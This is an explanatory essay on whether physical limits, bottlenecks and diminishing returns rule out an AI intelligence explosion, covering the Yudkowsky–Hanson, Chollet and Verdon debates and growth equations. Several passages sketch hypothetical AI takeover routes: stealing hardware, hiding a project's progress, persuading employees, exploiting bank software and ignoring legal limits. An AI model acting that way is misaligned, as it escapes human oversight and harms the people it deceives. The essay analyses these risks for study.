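# Physical limits and bottlenecks as accelerationist arguments against an intelligence explosion

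## The claim of an intelligence explosion and the kinds of limit set against it

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI systems, making progress faster and faster. The idea dates from 1965, and people have argued about it ever since. Those who reject it include accelerationists, who want AI to advance as quickly as possible. They argue that physics, energy, computing hardware, the need for experiments and the slow pace of change in the wider world rule out such an explosion. Economists who study growth have examined many of the same obstacles with more exact methods, and their conclusions are mostly conditional. Much depends on what exactly is supposed to grow explosively and what kind of obstacle it faces.

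### From Good to FOOM

The mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs, made the original argument in a single paragraph, which Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, quotes in full. In steps, the reasoning runs:

1. People will at some point build a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every kind of intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is a kind of intellectual work.
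3. So this machine can design a better machine than people can.
4. The better machine can do the same again, and so can its successor.
5. Each round brings enough improvement, soon enough, to keep the series going until human intelligence is far behind.

Good wrote that once machines could design better machines, there would "unquestionably" be an explosion. His argument depends heavily on this last step, but he gave no separate defence of it. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build such a machine within the twentieth century, according to organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good*. The date was wrong, but this doesn't affect the argument. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky cites, calls a version of the last step the "proportionality thesis": a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems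 it can design.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses a number from nuclear physics to frame the question of an intelligence explosion. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron produces by splitting atoms. The reaction dies out if k is below one and grows if k is above one. For AI, k would measure how much further improvement each improvement produces. Yudkowsky sketches a "fizzle" (k below one), in which the easy discoveries have run out and a million artificial geniuses achieve little more than one. In a "combustion" (k slightly above one), AI joins the economy gradually, growth quickens, and humans have some chance to react. In an explosion (k far above one), an AI rewrites its own software, or buys or steals more hardware, and improves itself greatly without waiting for anyone to build a chip factory.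 He adds that the behavior of uranium proves nothing about minds.

The explosive case is nicknamed "FOOM", a term that gave its name to a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on their blog in late 2008. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Yudkowsky's position there is more limited than the nickname suggests. He wrote that once an AI can improve itself strongly and sustainably, its abilities shoot up to near the limits of the hardware it is running on. He thought this could happen within a week, but that a FOOM of two years would "still carry the weight of the argument". Two years is longer than most people now mean by a fast takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI in a period that different authors put at anything from days to about a year.

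### Three things that might explode

People use "explosion" to describe growth in AI capability (what the best systems can do), the speed of AI research (how fast laboratories get through ideas and experiments), and economic output (the quantity of goods and services the world produces). A limit on one of these can leave the others unaffected.

Hanson's 1998 model is an example of economic output exploding without any mind becoming cleverer than existing humans. In the model, employers can run software copies of scanned human brains on as many computers as they can afford, and the world economy doubles in a matter of months. Yudkowsky cites it to distinguish this kind of economic speed-up from Good's thesis. Intelligence could also explode without output doing so. If one project's AI became vastly superhuman within a few weeks, that year's production statistics might look ordinary. Research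 can also speed up without much effect on capability. A laboratory whose AI systems do ten times the work will advance no faster than before if each improvement now takes ten times the work to find.

Hanson expected machines to take over most intellectual work eventually, but he doubted that a single project could outgrow the rest of the world along the way. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, a computer pioneer who set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help his team build better tools. The team produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, then lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. In Hanson's account, Engelbart had the key insights, but good tools also need thousands of small ones, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

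Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart could improve everything except the brains doing the improving. Human tools have changed enormously since the invention of farming, while the brain has stayed the same. An AI that could redesign its own workings would remove that fixed part, so the record of human technology would be a poor guide to its growth. Arguments from past bottlenecks to future ones still depend on whether this is right. Hanson called a lone runaway project unlikely but worth guarding against.

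### The two camps, and why speed matters to them

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement that began in 2022. Its followers believe faster technological progress is good and oppose restraints on AI. Its best-known founder is Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who worked on quantum computing at Google and then started Extropic, which designs physics-based hardware for AI. He posted anonymously as Beff Jezos until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*, an interview from the same month, he describes the movement as a response to growing pessimism about technology. Followers often call their opponents "doomers" or "decels".

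Those opponents are mostly safety advocates, who think advanced AI could be catastrophic and argue for precaution. Yudkowsky is the most prominent of those who expect a fast takeoff, but many safety advocates do not expect one. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats the alignment researcher Paul Christiano as the leading gradualist, though he still puts the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

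If an intelligence explosion cannot happen, people have time to notice and correct mistakes, and the case for restraining AI in advance weakens. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, written by the movement's founders, grounds its doctrine in thermodynamics. It rejects control from above and relies on markets and competition to adapt to each new technology as it arrives. This adaptation works by trial and error, so it needs enough time for errors to show. Someone who expects AI to go from human level to far beyond it in a month will think the first serious error could be impossible to correct, and will want precautions in place beforehand.

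A slow intelligence explosion gives people time to respond only if they know it has begun. In the 2008 debate, Hanson remarked that if a FOOM took two years and the AI became visible after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that projects have kept secrets for two years before.

The accelerationists also need a limit that slows the growth of intelligence without capping the level it can reach. The same *Notes* look forward to intelligence spreading to the stars, and state that science, technology and intelligence "still have very far to go". A barrier just above human level would rule out that programme.

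### Four kinds of limit

A **ceiling** is a level that growth cannot pass, however fast it is. A bathtub holds the same amount of water whether the tap drips or gushes. So a ceiling supports the conclusion that growth will stop, but doesn't show when.

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from the research group Forethought, estimates how far AI could advance in a software intelligence explosion, one driven only by better algorithms on a fixed stock of hardware. It measures the advance in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it. Forethought's guess, which it calls very uncertain, is that software could raise effective compute by about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten), or about forty doublings, before reaching a limit. In early 2025 the effective compute behind the largest training runs was doubling about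 every three months, including growth in hardware. At that pace, forty doublings would take ten years. At roughly one doubling a day, the highest speed Forethought considers possible in theory, they would take six weeks. The ceiling is the same in both cases, and it would rule out an explosion only if it were close to human level. Yudkowsky's FOOM already ends at a ceiling, set by the available hardware.

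A pizzeria with one oven won't sell many more pizzas if the owner hires ten more cooks. The oven is a **bottleneck**, a necessary input that grows slowly and cannot easily be replaced, so it limits how fast output can grow. Sales can still increase, but only as fast as the owner adds ovens, so a bottleneck argument concludes that growth is slow. For AI, the usual candidates are electricity, chips and laboratory experiments. Assessing any of them requires knowing how fast the scarce input grows and how far the plentiful one can substitute for it. The extra cooks, for example, might develop a thinner pizza that bakes in half the time.

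**Diminishing returns** set in when each improvement takes more effort than the last. If nothing offsets the extra effort, progress "fades out", with each round adding less than the one before, even though it never reaches a hard limit. The fizzle in Yudkowsky's paper works this way. Suppose that an AI which puts in an amount of work w gets back an improvement equal only to the logarithm of w. With logarithms to base ten, 1,000 units of work return 3 units. If the AI adds those 3 to its effort, 1,003 units return about 3.001, and later rounds barely raise that figure, so the AI does improve itself, but by almost nothing.

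But researchers may be getting better as discoveries get harder. In Forethought's analysis, progress speeds up if doubling research input more than doubles the output, and slows down if it less than doubles it. Forethought puts the chance that software alone meets the condition for speeding up at about one half, leaving aside human obstacles such as regulation. Later discoveries can therefore take more effort than earlier ones without ruling out an intelligence explosion, as long as the effort required doesn't rise too quickly.

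The last kind of limit is a **delay that cannot be shortened**. A gardener who breeds tomatoes outdoors gets one generation a summer, and a second garden would not bring the next summer any closer, unlike the pizzeria's second oven, which would have doubled its output. The conclusion is that each round takes time. According to LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a takeoff could last years or decades if, for example, an AI had to learn from events in the outside world that unfold at their own speed. Forethought's account gives very different delays for different parts of AI development: about three months to train a new leading model, many months to bring new chip technology into production, and years to build a chip factory.

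How much protection a delay gives depends on how much each round of improvement achieves. If a round takes three months, there are four in a year. An AI's capability on some measure would then grow sixteenfold in a year if each round doubled it, and ten-thousandfold if each round multiplied it by ten. In the first man-made chain reaction, in a uranium pile at Chicago in December 1942, the multiplication factor k was 1.0006. The number of neutrons doubled only every two minutes, because about 0.6 per cent of them came late, from the further decay of fission products. Yudkowsky notes that with the same k and no late neutrons, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. The delay slowed the growth enough for Enrico Fermi, who ran the experiment, to watch the readings rise and shut the pile down after twenty-eight minutes.

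An obstacle can be more than one kind of limit. Chip factories are a bottleneck while they are scarce, and they also impose a delay because a new one takes years to build, however much money is available. It is a mistake to cite one kind of limit in support of a conclusion that requires another. One example is "Computers obey the laws of physics, so AI cannot take off within a year," where the premise describes a ceiling but the conclusion concerns speed.

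David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, denied a rapid take-off on different grounds in August 2025. In a post reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), he observed that the leading models were clustering around similar benchmark scores and leapfrogging each other, which he thought should not happen if one of them had taken off.

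## "Intelligence is not magic": what the slogan says and what it leaves open

People who doubt that superintelligent AI would transform or endanger the world often say that "intelligence is not magic". They use the phrase for at least three different claims:

1. No mind, however intelligent, can break the laws of physics.
2. Intelligence achieves little without resources and data.
3. A superintelligence could do little that people cannot already do.

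Nearly everyone accepts that no mind can break the laws of physics. An intelligence explosion would hardly matter if a superintelligence could do little that people cannot, but physics alone doesn't establish that it would be so limited. Most of the disagreement is about how much intelligence can achieve when resources and data are scarce.

### The room that physics leaves

Safety advocates agree that physics limits any AI. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (December 2017), Yudkowsky wrote that even the smartest mind could not expand faster than light and would stop growing when it ran out of atoms and usable energy. He rejected the inference "bounded, therefore harmless" with the example of a supernova, which is not infinitely hot but is still too hot to survive in a fireproof suit.

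How much a ceiling on intelligence matters depends on how far above human level it lies. Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist, explained on The Intrinsic Perspective why he doubts that superintelligence is possible, and a reader replied with the example of speed. Machines can easily outrun people even though nothing can outrun light. A top sprinter covers about 12 metres a second and an airliner about 250, so the airliner is about twenty times faster but still moves at less than a millionth of the speed of light.

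In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, published on The Technium in 2017, Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, suggested that people might already be at or near the limit of intelligence. He argued that temperature, space and speed are all finite, so intelligence probably is too, and asked, "what evidence do we have that the limit is not us?" He gave no evidence that humans are the limit, and he accepted that machines already beat people at arithmetic and memory and will beat them at much else. His firmer claim was that no single machine will do everything better, because every design involves trade-offs.

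Hoel turned the trade-offs into a general principle. He asked readers to imagine an organism that resists heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, reproduces faster than any microbe and hunts better than a pack of orcas. Although anyone can define such a creature, none could exist, and Hoel thinks the same holds for minds. His reader replied that people outperform lizards at a huge variety of problems. Trade-offs become unavoidable only for a design already at the limit of what is possible, and humans may be far from it. Hoel later acknowledged that single AI systems now do well across many tasks. He expects human-equivalent AI in his lifetime but still doubts that it will have "genie-like" powers.

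Verdon's own programme depends on the limit being far off. In 2026 he told the physicist Steve Hsu, in Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, that with AI, "even once we reach human level, we're just getting started". He expects new kinds of computer to solve problems that people never could.

### Chollet and Kelly on why thinking is not enough

The most developed case that intelligence depends on its surroundings is "The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion", a 2017 essay by François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library. MIRI published Yudkowsky's passage-by-passage reply to it.

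Chollet argues that a brain needs a body, an upbringing and a culture to become intelligent. Children who grow up in the wild never acquire language, and he doubts that a newborn human brain in the body of an octopus would last more than a few days. He also argues that if the brain set the limit on what a person can achieve, people with extraordinary IQs would lead lives far outside the normal range and solve problems that everyone thought unsolvable, which in his view they don't. A gifted person born 10,000 years ago had much the same brain as a gifted person today but no writing, schooling, computers or science. Chollet concludes that "our environment, not our brain, is acting as the bottleneck".

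Chollet argues that no individual could build a machine more intelligent than a human. If anyone does it, it will be civilisation as a whole, working over generations. A superhuman AI would be one more contributor to civilisation, so it couldn't design its own successor alone either. Civilisation has also long used its tools to make better tools. Chollet thinks this loop of self-improvement has produced roughly linear progress, because each advance makes the next harder. Researchers must study for longer and specialise more narrowly, and the slowest-improving part of the system holds back the rest.

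Kelly objects to what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a shortage of intelligence holds progress back. He argues that no amount of thought about the existing literature will reveal how cells age, because it doesn't contain the necessary observations. Someone has to run the experiments, which can go no faster than the cell's metabolism. He says that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

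Kelly anticipates the objection that AI could simulate experiments instead of running them. He replies that a simulation runs faster than the real process only because it leaves something out, and researchers can learn whether the omission matters only by checking against the real process at its normal speed. He applies the same reasoning to AI research, since inventing new kinds of mind also takes data, trial and error. But he concedes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and he puts the chance of some kind of AI singularity above zero. His essay argues against instant progress, so someone who expects ten years' worth of science in one year could accept almost all of it.

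Later developments in AI weaken the argument of Chollet's essay. He wrote that a superhuman brain in an ordinary human body would probably achieve no more than a smart person does today. AI developers have instead built systems that learn from a large share of everything people have written and that run as many copies at once. These systems start with much of the cultural inheritance that Chollet considers essential. They don't start with laboratories or colliders, so Kelly's objection is less affected.

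### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky imagines showing the design of a modern air conditioner to someone living in 1517. The machine works because a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, which nobody knew in 1517. The person could inspect every part of the design without seeing that it would cool a house. Yudkowsky says 2017 has "magic" from the standpoint of 1517 in the sense that its strategies break no laws but work through laws the earlier observer has never heard of.

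The example is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI could do only what people can already imagine, but it is less useful against Kelly. The air conditioner came after 1517 by way of centuries of work with pumps, thermometers and sealed vessels, and a genius in 1517 who only thought harder would not have had the measurements that work produced. The example leaves open how much of the work a better mind could have skipped.

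Yudkowsky answers the argument from exceptional people by pointing out how alike all humans are. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger or ten thousand times faster than other people's, so the modest gap between him and everyone else is a poor guide to what a much larger difference would do. Yudkowsky says the same argument would let someone conclude that no human will ever walk on the Moon because even the cleverest chimpanzees don't build rockets.

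He also takes on Chollet's use of a mathematical result, the "no free lunch" theorem. According to the theorem, no method of solving problems beats random guessing on average across all possible problems, and Chollet inferred that there is no such thing as general intelligence. Yudkowsky's reply uses a coin of unknown bias. A rule that goes back to Laplace gives the chance that the next toss is heads, after M heads and N tails, as

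(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After 150 heads and 75 tails, Laplace's rule gives the next toss a 151/227 chance of heads, or about two thirds. If every sequence of tosses were equally likely, the rule would do no better than guessing, because past tosses would carry no information about the next one. If coins have stable biases, the rule soon predicts well whatever the bias is. A person is more general and can spot a repeating pattern such as heads, tails, tails, where Laplace's rule learns only that a third of the tosses are heads. The no-free-lunch theorem gives worlds without patterns the same weight as worlds with them, but our world has patterns. Some learners are therefore more general than others in our world, and the theorem doesn't show that humans are the most general.

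Yudkowsky's main evidence is AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory. People built up their knowledge of the board game Go over many generations, and even a very talented player who had to reinvent it alone would lose to a professional. AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and played against itself for three days. In this case at least, that was enough for one system to surpass the whole human tradition of play.

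But Go has fixed, known rules, so AlphaGo Zero could play millions of practice games inside a computer, each a perfect experiment that used almost no resources. Cancer researchers are still trying to discover the rules. The program's success therefore counts against Chollet's view that intelligence needs a culture to grow in, but it barely weakens Kelly's view that knowledge of the physical world needs experiments.

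Some important fields, such as mathematics, programming and code-breaking, do resemble Go in this respect. In early December 2026, after advances in cryptography, US security agencies and a group of companies including Amazon, Google and Anthropic called for a rapid move to new forms of encryption. Commenting on the news in *AI #197*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) warned that AI will acquire abilities "in ways you were not considering in advance", and that anyone with a fixed list of what AI can do is starting from a bad premise.

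In his reply, Yudkowsky agrees that any mind needs some experience before it can solve a particular problem, but argues that this doesn't mean it needs a lot, or so much that progress slows to a human pace. He guesses that if AI researchers could think a thousand times faster, while their computers stayed the same and they could run no new physical experiments, progress would be perhaps fifty times faster. These constraints would cancel 95 per cent of the speed-up, as Chollet and Kelly would predict, but the researchers would still get through a year's work in about a week.

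No measurement supports the figure of fifty, and the whole dispute depends on such figures. Yudkowsky's argument about the record of science is also weaker. He broadly agrees with Chollet that recent scientific progress has been linear, and attributes this to human bureaucracies getting in their own way. If the cause is instead that discoveries are getting harder to find, AI researchers would face the same difficulty.

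### Verdon's demand for a chain of events

Verdon turned the slogan into a challenge on the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023. He said he asks people who predict an AI catastrophe to trace a path through a "Markov chain of events" that ends in doom and to give "a good probability for each transition". A Markov chain is a series of states in which the chance of moving to the next state depends only on the present one. Verdon said the chain very often includes an "unphysical or highly unlikely" step.

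For a single story, his arithmetic is right. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole scenario has about an 11 per cent chance. If any step would break a law of physics, the chance is zero. Multiplying the steps together is a useful check because vivid, detailed stories tend to seem more probable than they are.

However, an outcome can come about in many ways, and its probability is the sum of the probabilities of all of them, including those nobody has thought of. Safety advocates often make this point with chess. A beginner playing Magnus Carlsen, long the world's top-ranked player, can be nearly certain of losing without being able to predict his moves. If Carlsen had just three sensible options at each of forty moves, he could choose among about twelve quintillion sequences, and the beginner's chance of naming the right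 one would be negligible. Anyone who could reliably predict Carlsen's moves would play as well as he does. Verdon's demand is therefore too strict a condition for taking a danger seriously.

The chess comparison also has a weakness. A beginner can be confident of losing to Carlsen because strong players have beaten weak ones countless times and both sides start with the same pieces. If Carlsen had only a king, he could not checkmate anyone, however well he played. Nobody has watched a superintelligence compete with humanity, and people disagree about what resources it would start with. Safety advocates don't need to describe every move an AI would make, but they do need to show that it could get enough money, machines and human help for its intelligence to matter.

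Verdon doesn't hold his own forecasts to the standard he sets. Just before he issued the challenge, he called the concentration of AI in very few hands one of the biggest existential risks, arguing that people do horrible things when power is too centralised. He based this on a general tendency in history and gave no chain of steps or probabilities. Fridman argued similarly, pointing out that the founders of the United States guarded against tyranny by thinking about human nature. In the 2026 interview on Manifold, Verdon imagined AI that masters quantum mechanics well enough to make matter assemble itself, again without giving probabilities.

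His phrase "unphysical or highly unlikely" also combines two very different faults. A physicist can check whether a step breaks a conservation law, but whether an AI could persuade an employee to help it, or find a flaw in a bank's software, is a judgement about people and engineering. On Manifold, Verdon said that the laws of physics are the only fundamental starting assumptions, and that bad assumptions can go unnoticed in purely verbal arguments. But the laws of physics already permitted air conditioners in 1517, and nobody could have used those laws alone to predict when air conditioners would arrive.

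### Feats that pass for magic

Another reply to the slogan is *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low*, by the pseudonymous writer Expertium, who grants that no intelligence can override physics, then lists human feats that many people would have called impossible. The first example is Trevor Rainbolt, an expert at GeoGuessr, a game in which players work out where a photograph was taken. In one video he identifies Indonesia from a picture of plain blue sky and Jordan from a stretch of pavement. The other examples include Magnus Carlsen, who played chess blindfolded against ten opponents at once, an FBI negotiator who persuaded two armed bank robbers over the telephone to surrender, and the drug lord Joaquín "El Chapo" Guzmán, whose business kept running while he was in prison.

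Expertium's readers on LessWrong disputed several examples in the list. The video shows only Rainbolt's best guesses, and he credits his skill largely to practice. Surrender may have been the robbers' best option anyway. Guzmán's associates brought him suitcases of cash for bribes, and his brother ran the cartel, so his case is better evidence for the power of money and connections than of intelligence.

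Even without those problems, the feats would support only the modest conclusion that being unable to imagine how anyone could do something is a bad reason for thinking that nobody can. They don't show that far greater feats are possible. Rainbolt's guesses surprise viewers because they don't know the clues he uses, and his skill fails when there are no more clues to find.

Scott Alexander ran a small test that shows this happening. In *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), he gave o3, then OpenAI's latest model, a series of increasingly difficult photographs. For a featureless plain near the border between Texas and New Mexico, it named the right region and picked a point about 110 miles away. It also recognised that a photograph of an invented flag planted in a heap of rocks was taken near Gorak Shep in Nepal. But it placed a student room in California at a university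 in Ohio, and a close-up of a Michigan lawn in the Pacific Northwest. Alexander was unnerved at first, and compared himself to a chimpanzee who feels safe up a tree because he doesn't know helicopters exist. He was somewhat calmer once he saw that the model was using clues a person could follow, such as vegetation, rock and the colour of the sky.

The misses are informative too, because a few blades of grass may not contain enough information to identify a town, however clever the model is. Some people who discuss AI risk on LessWrong also make this point. In *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded*, a pseudonymous computer scientist objects to stories in which a superintelligence draws "impossible inferences" from almost no data.

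### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers what would follow from what he calls powerful AI. He defines it as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He rejects two extreme views of its effects. The first is that it would transform the world within days. Intelligence, he writes, "isn't magic fairy dust", and even a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would have to wait for hardware and experiments. The second is that data and social obstacles already limit progress so much that more intelligence would add very little. He finds this equally implausible because he can think of hundreds of problems that a large group of very clever people would solve much faster.

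In place of both he borrows the economists' idea of a marginal return, the extra result from adding one more unit of an input while everything else stays the same. In an air force where every plane already has a pilot, the marginal return to pilots is zero. Amodei suggests asking the same about intelligence: how much does being smarter help with this task, and over what period? He lists five things that could run short when intelligence is plentiful:

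- The speed of the outside world. Cells, animals and machinery work at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data. Particle physicists have plenty of theories and too few accelerator results to choose between them.
- Intrinsic complexity. In a chaotic system, such as three bodies orbiting one another, even a very powerful AI could generally predict only slightly further ahead than people can now.
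- Constraints from humans, such as laws, the rules for clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits.
- Physical laws, including the speed of light and the minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information.

Only the physical laws are absolute, and Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around the other obstacles over time, for instance by developing a laboratory method that replaces experiments on live animals. He also uses Kelly's example of the collider, but adds that a superintelligence might get a bigger one built sooner.

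The human constraints also offer less protection against a dangerous AI than they seem to. They bind an AI that respects the law and avoids harming people, but, as Amodei notes, the situation would be different for an AI that doesn't share those aims. For example, rules on clinical trials can delay a cure, but they wouldn't slow down an AI that ignores them.

Amodei's example is biology, a field in which he has done research. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of the field's progress, and that many more talented researchers could raise the rate tenfold or more. He reasons that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck, and that many of the discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about the bacterial DNA sequences behind CRISPR since the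 1980s, for example, but took another 25 years to turn them into a gene-editing tool.

The CRISPR case is less clear than he makes it. Biologists did not work out what the sequences were for until the mid-2000s, when they matched the sequences against growing databases of virus genomes. Part of the 25 years was a wait for data that smarter scientists could not have avoided entirely by thinking.

Even when more intelligence improves performance on a task only slightly, the improvement can bring a disproportionate reward in a contest. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern gives this as one reason to reject the argument that AI must be weak because harder problems require steeply rising amounts of computation. If two firms bid for a contract, the slightly better bid wins all of it. Similarly, an AI whose price forecasts would barely improve with more intelligence could still take most of the profit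 from rivals whose forecasts were slightly worse.

Amodei expects powerful AI to help create still more powerful AI, but he thinks the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because the returns to intelligence diminish. Others who take the same obstacles seriously differ on how likely an intelligence explosion is. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, two researchers who forecast AI progress, discussed their estimates with the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts it above 50 per cent. Both thought the gap between them was not very large.

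## Exponential growth or a finite-time singularity

Some forecasts of an intelligence explosion use a formula in which AI capability becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, and the growth leading up to it is usually called hyperbolic. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in December 2023, Verdon said that growth can't become infinite in a finite time, because the light cone (the region that a signal moving at the speed of light can reach) and other physical limits restrict it. He expected one big exponential instead.

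The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), isn't sure that anyone who uses formulas for hyperbolic growth believes the quantity will really become infinite. People use them because hyperbolic growth might fit the facts for a while, and even a short while could be enough for an intelligence explosion.

### The growth equation

Much of the argument concerns one equation:

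dA/dt = cA^p

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it rises, and c is a constant that scales that rate. The exponent p determines how the rate changes as A grows. If p is 1, doubling A doubles the rate, so every doubling takes the same time and growth is exponential. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If p is above 1, each doubling is quicker than the last, and the times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite period.

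Suppose that A starts at 1 and c is 1 per year. The equation then gives these times:

| p | Formula for A after t years | A reaches 10 | A reaches 100 | A reaches 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)^2 | 4.3 years | 18 years | 1,998 years |
| 1 | e^t | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 13.8 years |
| 1.5 | (1 − t/2)^−2 | 1.4 years | 1.8 years | 1.998 years |

With p at 1.5, the first doubling takes about seven months and each later one takes about 70 per cent as long as the one before. The formula breaks down at two years, when A would be infinite.

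With a ceiling at 100, A no longer goes to infinity, but hyperbolic growth still takes it to 100 in 1.8 years, compared with 4.6 for exponential growth. Growth would probably slow near the ceiling, which would delay the arrival somewhat but wouldn't make the curve exponential. Verdon's premise therefore rules out the singularity but not the explosion. It would be a stronger objection to an explosion if the ceiling were very low. With a ceiling at 3, hyperbolic growth would reach it after ten months and exponential growth after thirteen, a difference that would hardly matter.

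Verdon's light-cone argument against a singularity also rules out permanent exponential growth. If a civilisation spreads in all directions at a fixed speed, its territory, and hence its energy and matter, grows with the cube of the time elapsed, and exponential growth eventually outpaces cubic growth. Verdon can answer that his exponential describes the long period before growth reaches these limits, but people who use hyperbolic models give the same answer.

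### A "coordinate singularity"

Verdon put the point differently in mid-2026, when he told Hsu on Manifold that the supposed singularity is a "coordinate singularity", a term from black hole physics. In an outside observer's coordinates, the equations break down at the black hole's horizon. That breakdown comes from the choice of coordinates, and someone who falls in crosses the horizon smoothly. Verdon thinks human level looks like a dramatic boundary because people have mapped intelligence with human abilities as the reference point. He expects AI to pass human level smoothly and go on to kinds of intelligence that humans don't have.

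Ord uses the same distinction and gives an example. If an AI system made fewer and fewer mistakes, its average time between failures could go to infinity on a definite date, even though the only change on that date would be its success rate reaching 100 per cent. He thinks the length of the tasks a system can complete, one of the most popular measures of AI progress, could go to infinity in much the same way while the system still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning.

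A change of scale doesn't remove every singularity. If A goes to infinity by a certain date, so does its logarithm. Smoothness also doesn't limit speed. With p at 1.5, the curve is smooth at every moment before it breaks down. The black hole is an awkward comparison for an optimist, since Verdon himself describes the horizon as "the point of no return". A traveller who notices nothing special while crossing it still can't come back, and safety advocates fear that kind of transition.

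### Why the exponential is a special case

Verdon expects exponential growth because of a feedback loop in which success brings more intelligence and resources to the next round of research. He described this loop on Manifold, saying that civilisation advances in proportion to its rate of discovery, which depends on how many highly intelligent minds are working in parallel, each having a stroke of genius at random intervals.

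If the number of minds is fixed and each advance adds a fixed amount to A, then A grows linearly (p = 0). If the number of minds instead grows in proportion to A, growth is exponential (p = 1). But an advance in AI often improves the whole system by some percentage, as when a better training method makes every later model 10% cheaper. If each advance raises A by a fixed percentage and the number of minds also grows in proportion to A, then A grows at a rate proportional to A², so p = 2 and growth is hyperbolic.

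People who expect a singularity rely on the same mechanism Verdon describes. To get exponential growth from it, he has to assume that ideas become harder to find at exactly the rate that offsets the growing number of minds. If the difficulty rises a little more slowly, growth is faster than exponential, and if it rises a little more quickly, growth is slower than exponential. Ord notes that economists call the exponential a "knife-edge" solution.

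Steady exponential growth does occur, however. Output per person in rich countries has grown at a fairly constant rate for generations. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones explained such growth by a rising population, which supplied more and more researchers while ideas became harder to find. Verdon could defend his exponential similarly, by naming an input that grows at its own steady rate and holds AI research to that rate. Chips and electricity are the obvious candidates. But this would be a bottleneck argument, and it would not depend on the light cone.

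### Returns to research

Jones's model also shows what diminishing returns have to do to prevent an explosion. Its central equation, in the form Ord gives, is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 to account for duplicated work, since twice as many researchers working at the same time usually produce less than twice as much. The exponent β is above zero, so each proportional improvement is harder to find than the one before.

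While people do the research, L doesn't depend on the software. Once AI systems do it, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Labour is then computing power multiplied by A. With computing power held fixed, the equation becomes

dA/dt = constant × A^(1+λ−β)

This is the growth equation again, with p = 1 + λ − β. Growth is faster than exponential when λ/β is greater than 1. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson used this ratio, known as r, to frame their March 2025 analysis for Forethought of the prospects of a software intelligence explosion. The ratio measures how many times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

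If λ is 1 and β is 0.5, then r is 2 and p is 1.5, as in the last row of the table. Growth is then hyperbolic even though ideas get steadily harder to find. If β is 2 instead, then r is 0.5 and p is 0, so the software improves linearly.

Researchers estimate r by comparing how many times the efficiency of some kind of software has doubled with how many times the cumulative effort behind it has doubled. These estimates are rough because people disagree about whose work to count, and because the computing power available for experiments also grew each year, which may have caused some of the progress that the estimates attribute to labour. Forethought's even odds that software alone clears the threshold reflect this uncertainty.

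Ord adds that a model of this sort describes an explosion of labour more than of intelligence, because the number of AI researchers grows but their intelligence doesn't. He therefore regards it as something of a lower bound. The AI systems could also work on becoming smarter, and presumably would whenever that was more productive.

### The case for steep diminishing returns

Ed Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in January 2018 that self-improvement need not lead to an explosion. In *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the first of a series of posts for the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, he wrote that "virtually nothing in the natural or human world" grows faster than exponentially over time. Christiano, the gradualist among safety advocates, objected in the comments that the world's population once grew by 0.001 per cent a year, then by 0.01,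 then 0.1, then 1 per cent. Almost every measure of human output showed the same acceleration over the long run, although output has grown roughly exponentially since 1950.

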